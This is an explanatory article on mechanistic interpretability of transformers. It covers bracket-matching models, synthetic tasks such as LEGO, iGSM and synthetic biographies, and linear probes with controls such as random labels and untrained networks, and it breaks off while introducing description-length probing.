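# Finding Mechanisms in Transformers with Synthetic Tasks and Statistical Probing

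## What does it mean to find a mechanism inside a transformer?

A transformer is a kind of neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Most large language models are transformers. Engineers design the chain of operations, but a training procedure sets the parameters, and nobody can tell what the network does with a sentence just by reading the parameters. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that looks for mechanisms inside these models. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a behaviour, described as steps on quantities the model represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, who started much of this work, compares it to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the parameters are the program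 file and the network's architecture is the machine that runs it.

### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer given the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here each word can count as one token. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds information about the token's position. Each layer updates the vectors at all positions, and the vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position on its own.

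The parts that move the information are attention heads. At position $t$ a head computes a query vector $q_t$, and for every position $j$ up to $t$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, all from the hidden states. It then gives position $j$ the weight

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_i}}$$

(leaving out a scaling constant), averages the values with these weights, and adds the result, after one more multiplication, to the hidden state at $t$. In the example, a head at "cabinet" might put nearly all its weight on "keys" and so copy over the information that the subject is plural. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Are" should get a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular.

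Training starts with random parameters. The model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of repetitions in the trillions. No one specifies how the information that "keys" is plural should reach the place where the verb comes. Researchers can record the output of every component, called its activation, and even change it while the model runs, but these data alone don't explain how the model works.

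### A model that closes brackets

Brackets make a cleaner example than English, because a short program can compute every relevant fact about a string of them. The strings in which every bracket closes in the right order form a Dyck language. The nesting depth is the number of brackets still open after each token. In `([{}])`, it goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. After `([{}`, two brackets are still open and the more recent one is `[`, so the only closing bracket that can come next is `]`.

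*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes what a next-token model has to predict after each bracket. Any opening bracket may come next if the depth is below the permitted maximum, the matching closing bracket may come next if the depth is above zero, and an end marker may come next if the depth is zero. One could instead ask the model whether whole strings are well formed, but that requires malformed strings, and it is hard to invent ones that the model cannot spot by a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers without using the nesting structure.

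Depth is a latent variable here. The generator of the strings tracks it, but it never appears in the text. Hand-built transformers for bracket problems suggest that a model can get every prediction right without storing the depth anywhere.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a hand-built design that counts brackets, using two layers with one head each. The first head attends equally to all tokens so far, with a value of +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. After `([{}` the average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, which is the depth divided by the number of tokens. The MLP turns this average into a separate vector for each depth. The second head uses that vector to find the latest opening bracket at the same depth, here the `[` in second place.

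*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) builds a checker that cancels pairs instead of counting, for strings with one type of bracket nested at most two deep. In `(()())`, the first round marks the two inner pairs, because each is an opening bracket directly followed by a closing one. The second round ignores the marked brackets, which makes the two outer brackets neighbours, and marks them as well. The string is well formed if no bracket remains unmarked. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) contrasts this checker, which stores one bit at each position to record whether the bracket has been matched, with one that keeps a running balance. The two checkers give the same verdicts on strings within the depth limit, so an observer could not work out which one was running from any number of correct verdicts on those strings.

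### Behaving, encoding, using

Three different claims about a bracket model are easy to confuse. The first is that the model picks the right closing bracket. The second is that its hidden states encode the depth, so someone with access to them could work the depth out. The third is that the model computes its answer from the encoded depth and would answer differently if that depth were different. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and showing that the model has a mechanism requires establishing the third.

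Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested all three on the same small models in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. On new strings, the models chose correctly in 98.2 to 100 per cent of cases where the matching opening bracket lay at least ten positions back.

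To test for encoding, they used probes, which are small classifiers or regressions trained to predict a chosen property from the hidden states of a frozen model. Their probe predicted depth from the hidden states after the last layer, and its predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67, where 1 would be perfect. On four harder versions of the task, a depth probe accounted for between 71 and 89 per cent of the variation in depth. The hidden states therefore contained information about depth, though somewhat imprecisely. A probe's success shows only that the information is present, because the probe is separate from the model, which may have no component that does anything similar.

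Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention, a change to an activation while the model runs. Sharma and colleagues deleted the directions in the hidden states where the probe had found depth, and accuracy on the harder tasks did not change. They then blocked the attention link from a closing bracket's position to the matching opening bracket. Accuracy on those long-distance cases fell by 0.967, to nearly zero. Blocking a random link instead reduced accuracy by 0.014.

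These models may still use depth despite the accuracy result. The accuracy score counts only whether the model picks the right type of closing bracket. Depth matters most for other predictions, such as whether the string may end or whether there is room for another opening bracket, and deleting depth could impair those without lowering the score. The deletion may also have come too late to affect attention. The probe worked on hidden states after the last layer, when attention has already fetched the matching bracket. If the deletion took place at the same point, as the description of the method suggests, it could not have disturbed the fetching. Sharma and colleagues also ran a test closer to the attention step, using a second probe for the distance between brackets in the nesting tree. When they removed probe-derived directions from the head's queries and keys, the attention weight on the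 right opening bracket dropped by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that the attention step probably uses some of what the probes find. A claim that the model uses depth therefore needs to specify for which prediction and at which step.

A different model does seem to rely on something like depth. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the parameters to zero, leaving few connections to trace. One behaviour they analysed was closing lists, which takes one square bracket for a flat list and two for a nested one. A detector activates on opening square brackets. A head in layer 2 averages that detector over the whole text, and a head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no signal for whether the list is nested. This is nearly the first step of the hand-built counter, except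 that closing brackets subtract nothing in the circuit as Gao and colleagues describe it.

An account this specific predicts the model's mistakes. Stray opening brackets in a code comment before the list should raise the average and make the model close a flat list twice. A very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it only once. Both errors occurred, and dilution also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability, trained without forcing any parameters to zero. This is much better evidence that the model uses the quantity than a probe score, because the explanation predicted the errors before they were observed. It also shows that "depth" is a slightly inaccurate name for the quantity, which is closer to the density of opening brackets and correlates with depth in typical lists.

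### Two ways of looking

Some researchers study transformers with synthetic tasks. They write a program that generates the training text, so they know every latent variable in it. They then train transformers on that text from scratch and probe the hidden states over many inputs, and often over many models. Sébastien Bubeck gave this approach a name and a rationale in his talk *Physics of AI*, which was on Microsoft Research's site by March 2023. He proposed studying deep learning roughly as physicists study nature, through controlled experiments and toy mathematical models, without insisting on full rigour. His example of such an experiment was LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations), in which researchers watch transformers learn to solve simple systems of linear equations.

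Two months later, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) published the first part of *Physics of Language Models*, a series with a similar outlook. They trained five variants of the GPT-2 architecture on seven artificial grammars. They rejected brackets as too easy, because it is immediately clear that the two symbols in `()` belong together. They wanted a hard task with a textbook solution, because in their view one can only argue that a model's hidden states line up with an algorithm if that algorithm is already known. They acknowledge that this restricts the method, since for almost all the impressive skills of large models, no such algorithm exists.

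When Zeyuan Allen-Zhu presented *Physics of Language Models* as a tutorial at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, the series covered language structure, reasoning and knowledge. According to the tutorial's abstract, the aim is to find "universal laws of all LLMs, not just a specific version". Allen-Zhu (2025) has since extended the series to architecture design.

In a part of the series on school mathematics, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied their own models instead of existing, far more capable ones because nobody knows what is in the existing models' training text. If that text included a test problem, or the same problem with other numbers, a right answer may be recall. With generated problems, they could test their models on solution patterns that were not in the training data. They could also look inside their own models, which outsiders cannot do with GPT-4.

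The other approach begins with a trained model and one thing it does. In its founding essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked what one could learn by spending thousands of hours on the individual neurons and connections of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found what they called circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. For instance, neurons that respond to curves take input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, through strong positive connections arranged in the shape of the curve. With this understanding, they could set the connections by hand and get a neuron that behaved much like the learned one.

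Olah and colleagues were drawn to small circuits because claims about them can be proved wrong. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its connections will change, whereas claims about a whole network are usually too vague to disprove. They acknowledged that each finding covers very little. They also had only anecdotal evidence that the same circuits form in other networks, though they suspected that this generally happens.

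Olah's later note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists things that are easier to do in an artificial network than in a brain, including recording every neuron for any number of inputs, seeing the strength of every connection, and switching neurons off at will. Different laboratories can also study the same network, while a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron will soon lose access to it. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah writes that analogies with physics encourage people to look at the big picture, while analogies with biology lead them to study the details of internal structure.

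The two approaches can be combined, and people who study circuits often train small models on synthetic tasks themselves. The bracket study uses generated strings and probes, and also searches for the responsible attention link. Sharma and colleagues repeated the training from several random starting points. One of the resulting models fetched the bracket in the first layer's attention, while the others did so in the second, and its accuracy was comparable to theirs. A careful study of that model alone would have correctly reported a different circuit, so a circuit found in one network may not hold for others trained on the same task.

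## How is a synthetic task designed to reveal how a model works?

The designer of a synthetic task writes the program that generates the training text, and any flaw in that program weakens the conclusions about the model. The program therefore has to meet several requirements.

A synthetic task should record its latent variables, because training a probe requires the correct label for each hidden state. A program can record these labels automatically, whereas people would have to label ordinary text by hand and would make mistakes. The task should also have a known algorithm, so that researchers can use its steps to work out which intermediate quantities to look for inside the model and in what order they should appear.

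The difficulty of a synthetic task should be adjustable, ideally through a single number such as the length of a chain of reasoning. Researchers can then test out-of-distribution performance by training a model on short chains and testing it on longer ones. A model that has learned a general procedure should still solve chains at least somewhat longer than those in training. To rule out recall, the training data must not contain the test problems, even with different names and numbers. The task should also have no easy shortcut, because a model that finds one need not compute the quantities the designer wants to study. The designer should be able to change one factor while holding the rest fixed. If two models differ in both architecture and training text, the designer can't tell which difference made them behave differently.

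Shortcuts are the hardest of these problems to deal with, because a designer can block only the ones that somebody has thought of.

### LEGO and the counting of minus signs

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, ran into such a shortcut in the task that Bubeck later used to illustrate physics-style experiments. A LEGO input is a shuffled list of variable assignments, and the model has to give the value of every variable. For example:

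`c = -b; a = +1; d = +c; b = -a`

In the simplest version, every value is +1 or −1. The obvious algorithm is a loop. It starts with `a` = 1, finds the clause that uses `a`, and gets `b` = −1. It then gets `c` = 1 from `b` and `d` = 1 from `c`. The $i$-th variable in the chain has the value $v_i = g_i v_{i-1}$, where $g_i$ is the sign in its clause and $v_0 = 1$. These values are the latent variables, and the length of the chain sets the difficulty.

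Most of the experiments used chains of 12 variables, which allow well over a billion possible sentences. Zhang and colleagues generated 120,000 sentences for training and 12,000 for testing, and checked that no sentence appeared in both sets.

To also test the models on longer chains than those in training, they gave every sentence 12 clauses but limited the training signal to the first six variables in the chain. The clauses came in random order, so those six variables could be anywhere in the text, and the models got practice at every position. Longer test sentences would have put tokens at positions the models had never seen in training, and the models might have failed for that reason alone.

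Zhang and colleagues compared two architectures, BERT and ALBERT. In both, each position can attend to the whole input, including later tokens. BERT has separate parameters for each of its 12 layers, while ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer and so repeats one computation 12 times. When the training signal covered all 12 variables, both models learned to solve new sentences. When the signal covered only six, BERT did only slightly better than chance on the seventh variable, while ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth.

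To test whether ALBERT runs a loop, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each variable's value from the hidden state after each layer. These probes can only take weighted sums of the hidden state's entries. With each layer of ALBERT, the probes could read values further along the chain, at a fairly steady rate. Progress in BERT was less even. ALBERT's steady progress fits a loop, but a loop that resolves one variable per layer can handle only 12 variables in 12 layers. Models with 12 layers generalised even better on chains of 20, after training on the first 14 variables, so the researchers concluded that these models may have been using a more compact method.

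The shortcut concerns the last variable. Multiplying out the chain gives

$$v_n = g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n,$$

so the last value is +1 if the sentence has an even number of minus signs and −1 if it has an odd number. The last variable is also easy to spot, because it is the only one that appears just once. The example has two minus signs, so `d` must be 1, and a model can get this right without knowing `b` or `c`.

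Randomly initialized models trained on all 12 variables seem to have found this shortcut. Their accuracy on the last variable rose before accuracy on almost all the others. It then fell and rose again with the rest, which suggests that the models replaced the shortcut with a method that worked on every variable. Zhang and colleagues inferred the counting from this odd order of learning and did not find the count inside the network.

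To measure the harm, they trained some models on the first five variables in the chain and others on the first five and the last. The models that also trained on the last variable had strictly more information, yet did worse on the next variables along the chain.

Changing the data or the training signal can block the shortcut of counting signs. If the training signal leaves out the last variable, counting signs doesn't help the model in training. If a sentence repeats a clause, or has two variables that branch off from the same one, the count can give the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also built a version of LEGO from the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle. The order of a rotation and a reflection affects the result, so counting the operations no longer determines the last value.

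Changing the model's initial parameters can also prevent the shortcut. A BERT already trained on ordinary text did not learn the last variable ahead of the others, and it handled longer chains far better. Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens made no difference, so this advantage did not come from already knowing what the symbols mean. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some of the pretrained BERT's heads attend from a token to other copies of the same token, while others attend to neighbouring tokens. Solving LEGO requires both patterns, one to connect the two mentions of `b` and the other to carry a value across a clause. So they trained two heads in each layer of randomly initialized models to produce these patterns on random strings of tokens. When these models were then trained on LEGO, they also avoided the shortcut, and they had much of the pretrained BERT's advantage without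 having seen real text.

ALBERT's shared layers did not have this effect, since ALBERT also learned the shortcut first when it started from random parameters. Its advantage on longer chains does not seem to come simply from having fewer parameters, because a BERT narrowed to about the same number of parameters failed even on short chains. This control is imperfect, though, since narrowing BERT also shrinks its hidden states.

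A shortcut that a model learns early in training may persist even when the data improves. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) trained BERT and ALBERT on a series of small LEGO tasks, each using part of the triangle version. They looked closely at models with six layers and one head per layer. In ALBERT, each clause attended mainly to the preceding one, as in a loop. In BERT's later layers, all the clauses attended to a single token in the first clause. When the training data then gradually combined the separate tasks, ALBERT ended up about as good as an ALBERT trained on the full task throughout. BERT remained worse than a BERT trained on the full task throughout, and Redman and colleagues think its early shortcut had become entrenched. They acknowledge that attention patterns alone do not prove that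 ALBERT runs a loop.

In all these experiments, the model gives its answers all at once. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) instead uses a version of LEGO in which the answers follow the assignments as additional clauses, so a next-token model writes out the values one by one.

### Building a maths problem from a graph

Ye and colleagues also wanted written solutions, but for problems in which one quantity can depend on several others and many quantities are irrelevant. They named their generator iGSM after GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and the "i" stands for infinite.

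The program first builds a structure graph, which fixes what exists in the problem. It takes a few layers from a hierarchy, such as schools, classrooms and backpacks, chooses two to four items for each layer, and draws edges between neighbouring layers. In one small example, Central High has film studios, and Riverview High has film studios and dance studios. Each dance studio holds school daypacks, and each film studio holds school daypacks and messenger backpacks. Each of these six edges stands for a number that the problem has to specify, such as the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio. Totals, such as the number of backpacks in Central High, follow from the structure, and the problem has no separate sentences for them.

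A dependency graph then specifies how to calculate each quantity. A quantity can depend on up to four things, one of which may be a random constant. The program starts from the quantity in the question and works backwards, adding only quantities that something already in the graph depends on, so everything in this part of the graph is necessary for the answer. It then adds unnecessary quantities as distractions. If these depended on arbitrary earlier quantities, most of them would come late in any order of calculation, which might reveal that they are unnecessary. So about half of them may depend only on random constants and on certain other distractions.

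In the example, the question asks for the number of backpacks in Central High, and the answer depends on these quantities:

| Quantity | Where its rule comes from | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School daypacks in each dance studio | Problem text | 17 | 17 |
| Messenger backpacks in each film studio | Problem text | 13 | 13 |
| Film studios in Central High | Problem text | 17 + 13 = 30 | 7 |
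| School daypacks in each film studio | Problem text | 12 + (13 + 7) = 32 | 9 |
| All backpacks in each film studio | Structure graph | 9 + 13 = 22 | 22 |
| Backpacks in Central High | Structure graph | 7 × 22 = 154 | 16 |

The program writes one English sentence for each of the six edges and shuffles the sentences. Here the first sentence is about the film studios in Riverview High, which have no bearing on the answer, and the two quantities given as plain numbers come last. A model therefore cannot calculate in the order of the text. It also has to treat daypacks and messenger bags as backpacks, which it can learn to do only from many problems.

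To write the solution, the program assigns a random letter to each necessary quantity and calculates the quantities in an order that ensures each one's inputs are already known. A typical sentence is "Define Film Studio's Messenger Backpack as W; so W = 13." The solution never mentions Riverview High, which isn't needed for the answer. Because the training solutions contain only necessary steps, researchers can study when a trained model determines which steps are necessary. Because the format is fixed, a program can check every line of the model's solution as well as the final number.

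All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts, and the 30 film studios become 7. This keeps every number between 0 and 22, and even a small model can memorise a multiplication table of that size. When the model gets a problem wrong, the likely cause is therefore its reasoning rather than its multiplication. Ye and colleagues add that their conclusions still hold with a much larger modulus, such as 2,003.

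Two settings control the difficulty. One limits how many quantities the problem specifies; the example specifies six. The other sets the number of operations in the solution. Copying a given number counts as one operation and adding three terms counts as two, so the example takes seven. In training, the medium dataset allows up to 20 specified quantities and 15 operations, and the hard dataset allows up to 28 and 21. The tests go up to 23 operations for the medium dataset and 32 for the hard one. Ye and colleagues kept these harder test problems about as long in tokens as the training problems, so that a failure would reflect longer reasoning rather than longer text.

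The training data deliberately includes many easy problems because they speed up learning. The program draws two random numbers up to the limit and uses the smaller one as the number of operations. With a limit of 15, the chance of getting 15 operations is 1 in 225.

A model could do well by memorising solutions and filling in new names and numbers. To check whether this was feasible, Ye and colleagues reduced each solution to a template. They replaced every number with 0, renamed the variables in order of appearance, and kept only the type of each quantity (specified in the text or implied by the structure). They estimate at least 7 billion templates for medium problems with exactly 15 operations, and at least 90 trillion for hard problems with exactly 21.

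These lower bounds rest on the birthday paradox, the fact that even a small group of people is quite likely to include two with the same birthday. A sample of $M$ problems contains about $M^2/2$ pairs. If there are $N$ equally likely templates, about $M^2/(2N)$ of these pairs should match. So if 100,000 random problems include no match, $N$ is probably in the billions. The main model has roughly 100 million parameters, far too few to store that many templates. It could still memorise shorter fragments and combine them, which is one reason to also test it on longer solutions.

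Ye and colleagues also had to keep the test templates out of the training data. LEGO's training and test sets were finished lists that could be compared, but iGSM keeps generating new problems throughout training. Ye and colleagues therefore use a hash function, which turns each template into a number that looks random but is always the same for that template. The program divides this number by 23 and uses the problem for training if the remainder is below 17, and for testing otherwise. The same template can therefore never appear in both training and testing, whatever names and numbers it comes with.

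### Changing the training text to see how models store facts

A designer can also make the training text the experimental variable. Allen-Zhu and Li did this in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, which is about how models store and retrieve facts. They invented 100,000 people to ensure that no model had already seen the test questions.

Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, all chosen independently at random, and a city of work that depends on the employer. A biography has one sentence for each of these six facts, and the program picks the wording of each sentence from about 50 options. In the basic dataset, each person has one biography, the facts always come in the same order, and the full name appears only at the beginning. Because the facts are independent, a model cannot work out someone's employer from general patterns and must memorise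 it.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters from scratch on all the biographies. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

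They then changed only the biographies, keeping the people, the facts, the architecture and the training settings the same:

| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person, facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five per person in different wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person in the same wording, random orders | 70% |
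| Five per person in different wordings, random orders | 96.6% |

To find out why rewriting helps so much, they probed the hidden states after the last layer at six positions in each biography, just before each of the six facts. In the basic model, a probe for the employer scored about 2 per cent until the token right before the employer's name, where it rose to almost 100 per cent. Always guessing the most common employer would score 1.5 per cent. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes for all six facts scored nearly 100 per cent at the first position, where the text so far contains the person's name but none of the facts.

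The basic model seems to have linked the employer to the text before it. It had learned something like "the person with this birthday who went to this university works at Meta", so a question that gave only the name did not contain enough to retrieve the employer. The result for birth dates, which always came right after the name, fits this explanation: the model answered 33 per cent of the questions about them, far more than for the other facts.

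Allen-Zhu and Li tested the explanation more directly with another dataset, in which they grouped the facts into pairs. They fixed the order within each pair, so that the university always came before the subject of study, for example, but shuffled the pairs. Probes predicted the subject much better from positions after the university than from positions before it.

They also gave the models only a person's name and trained probes to predict the facts from the final hidden state. Across datasets, the probes' accuracy closely tracked the models' accuracy on the test questions. None of the probes in these experiments was strictly linear, because each could also make a small trainable change to the model's input embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token. Some of a probe's accuracy could therefore come from what the probe itself learned. But the same kind of position probe scored 2 per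 cent on one model and almost 100 per cent on another, so the difference must come from what the models had stored.

A model can learn to answer questions about people with only one biography each if its training text includes several biographies each for other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. Accuracy on questions about the people with one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their biographies had not changed and the model had trained only on questions about celebrities. Adding general text instead did not have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into the training text from the start also helped. Even with one biography per person, the model then correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half.

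Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, investigated why mixing works. They taught facts about 10,000 invented people to three existing language models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters. They trained some copies on the biographies first and the questions afterwards, and others on a mixture of the two. Both groups stored the biographies, but the copies trained on the mixture scored more than 38 percentage points higher on questions about people about whom the training data contained no questions.

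For each fact, they compared the hidden state just before the model produces it in a biography with the hidden state just before it answers the matching question. For one type of fact in a Llama model, the two states were similar for 76 per cent of people after mixed training, but for only 20 per cent after training in two stages. When the states were not similar, recall usually failed. They propose that in mixed training, the updates from biographies and questions push the hidden states in the same direction, so that a question leads to the place where the model stored the fact from the biography. After two-stage training, the model relied on all the preceding text in a biography, while after mixed training it relied mainly on the person's name and the words for the type of fact. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar in much smaller models.

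The link between similarity and recall is weaker evidence than it seems. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues compared the hidden states only along certain directions, which they chose partly because those directions separated failed recalls from successful ones. They also call part of their evidence causal, although it comes from applying a probe to hidden states, not from an intervention.

Since the generator makes all the random choices, researchers can also calculate how much information the data contains. The biographies have 200 × 12 × 28 possible birth dates, so a date carries about 16 bits, and the five independent facts about a person total about 47 bits. Using datasets with known amounts of information, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in Part 3.3 that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. In Part 3.2, they found that models that retrieve facts well still struggle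 to use them for even the simplest classifications, such as whether a person's attribute is even or odd.

### What the design rules out

The main drawback of this control is that the designer decides in advance what structure there is to find. The facts in the biographies are almost all independent, so these experiments cannot show how a model would use the many connections between facts about real people. iGSM leaves out difficult arithmetic and most common sense, so it reveals little about how models handle either. A mechanism that depends on features missing from the synthetic data cannot appear in models trained on that data, even if it is important in models trained on ordinary text.

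Probes can also detect only quantities that somebody has thought to label, and a model may well use a different one. A probe for nesting depth would probably have scored well on the list-closing model that Gao and colleagues studied, without revealing that its circuit tracked something slightly different. The probes used on LEGO did not test for the number of minus signs either, and Zhang, Backurs and colleagues noticed the shortcut only because the models learned the last variable too early.

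## How does a probe turn hidden states into evidence?

Probing starts with a trained model and a property that someone can label, such as the nesting depth after each bracket or the part of speech of each word. Researchers freeze the model's parameters, run the model on many texts, and save the hidden state at every position after a chosen layer. They pair each hidden state with its label and set some of the pairs aside. They train the probe on the remaining pairs to predict the label from the hidden state, and score it on the pairs they set aside.

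The most common probe is linear. For a property with a fixed set of possible labels, it computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $A$ has one row of weights for each label. Each row gives a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, and $b$ adds a constant to each sum. Softmax turns the results into probabilities in the same way as in attention, by taking exponentials and dividing by their total. For brackets nested up to 10 deep, $A$ would have 11 rows, one for each depth from 0 to 10. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to give the correct labels higher probabilities. Most probes read one position at a time, though the ones that Allen-Zhu and Li used on their grammars combine several.

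### Splitting the data and scoring the probe

Hidden states from the same text resemble one another. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the probe may score well just by recognising the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from models that were writing out their reasoning. They trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into a run where the model has to answer at once would produce the right answer. They divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four, so no chain of reasoning appeared in both a probe's training data and its test data.

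*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) probed for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. It used different words in the training and test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising the count for each word.

A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how accurate guessing would be. In one of Mehrafarin and Konstas's models, only 17 per cent of the hidden states led to the right answer on average, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right about 83 per cent of the time. They therefore report the chance that the probe ranks a random hidden state that led to a right answer above a random one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and their probes for this model averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks.

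### Why researchers prefer simple probes

A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, so if it scores well, the property can be recovered with very little computation. Attention heads form their queries, keys and values from weighted sums of the hidden state too. The next layer could therefore read the property just as easily, though the probe's score doesn't show whether it does.

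A linear probe misses anything the hidden states encode only nonlinearly. In LEGO, the second variable in the chain has the value $v_2 = g_1 g_2$, the product of two signs. If a model stores $g_1$ and $g_2$ in separate entries of the hidden state, a linear probe can read either sign but not their product. The four combinations of signs form the corners of a square, with a product of +1 at two opposite corners and −1 at the other two, and no straight line separates the two pairs.

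A probe with its own hidden layer can multiply the signs and get $v_2$ right every time, but then the probe has computed $v_2$ instead of the model. A successful nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence that the model computed the information. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, since a nonlinear probe may still recover it.

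### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers, rather than attention layers, on top of its word embeddings. Their probes assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in hand-labelled English sentences.

For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so "pizza" might count as a verb in every sentence. No rule of English connects words to these tags, so the probe has to memorise them one by one. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo's first layer, the results were:

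| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe has over a million parameters and the linear one about 46,000. The extra capacity gained only a tenth of a point on the real task, but it let the probe memorise nearly all of the random task. It also seems to have caused new errors. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the large probe often tagged the word ending in "-s" as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name, which the linear probe was less able to do.

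Simple probes are not always best, however. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0 per cent and a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3. The second probe's selectivity was −0.7, meaning it did slightly better on the random version of the task than on the real one. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simplest probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, and that a less selective probe may be worth using to find it.

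Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The linear probe had higher accuracy on the first layer than on the second (97.2 per cent against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Accuracy alone would suggest that the first layer represents parts of speech slightly better. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so identifying the word is often enough to predict it.

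### Can a probe read random labels from the model?

A probe's accuracy on a control task can depend on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters. A linear probe scored 48.8 per cent on GPT-2 and 35.8 per cent on the random copy, while a larger probe scored 69.6 and 45.7 per cent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the hidden states encode the property, which assumes that success on the control task comes only from the probe.

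The random tag depends only on the word, and hidden states carry information about the word that may be easy or hard for a probe to read. Accuracy on the random tags, which selectivity subtracts, therefore depends on the model as well as the probe. Li and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data, so part of the drop may reflect slower learning on the random network. But Hewitt and Liang's results also show that the network matters. When they replaced ELMo's two layers with untrained ones, accuracy on the random tags was 75.7 per cent, higher than on either trained layer.

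*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to follow 12 properties through the training of two language models. For statistics about pairs of words, it adapts the control by giving each pair a random value.

### Untrained networks as a control

Another control, the random-network baseline, keeps the real labels but trains the same probe on an untrained network of the same architecture. The probe's score can be surprisingly high. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 96.3 per cent of words correctly when untrained layers replaced ELMo's, 0.3 points below its score on the trained second layer. Li and colleagues found a much larger gap for GPT-2, with 89.6 per cent on the trained model and 38.8 per cent on the random one.

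Part of the difference probably comes from which parameters each team randomized. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, so their baseline isolates what training added above those embeddings. Li and colleagues reset every parameter, so theirs isolates what training added anywhere in the network.

For bracket depth, this baseline could be high for another reason. An untrained attention head typically spreads its weight almost evenly over the text so far, so it averages over opening and closing brackets, much as the first head of the hand-built counter does. A probe might therefore recover depth fairly well from an untrained network.

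### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With a probe, she can send a label in $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives that label. This is one bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at 0.99. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the bits needed to convey it count too.

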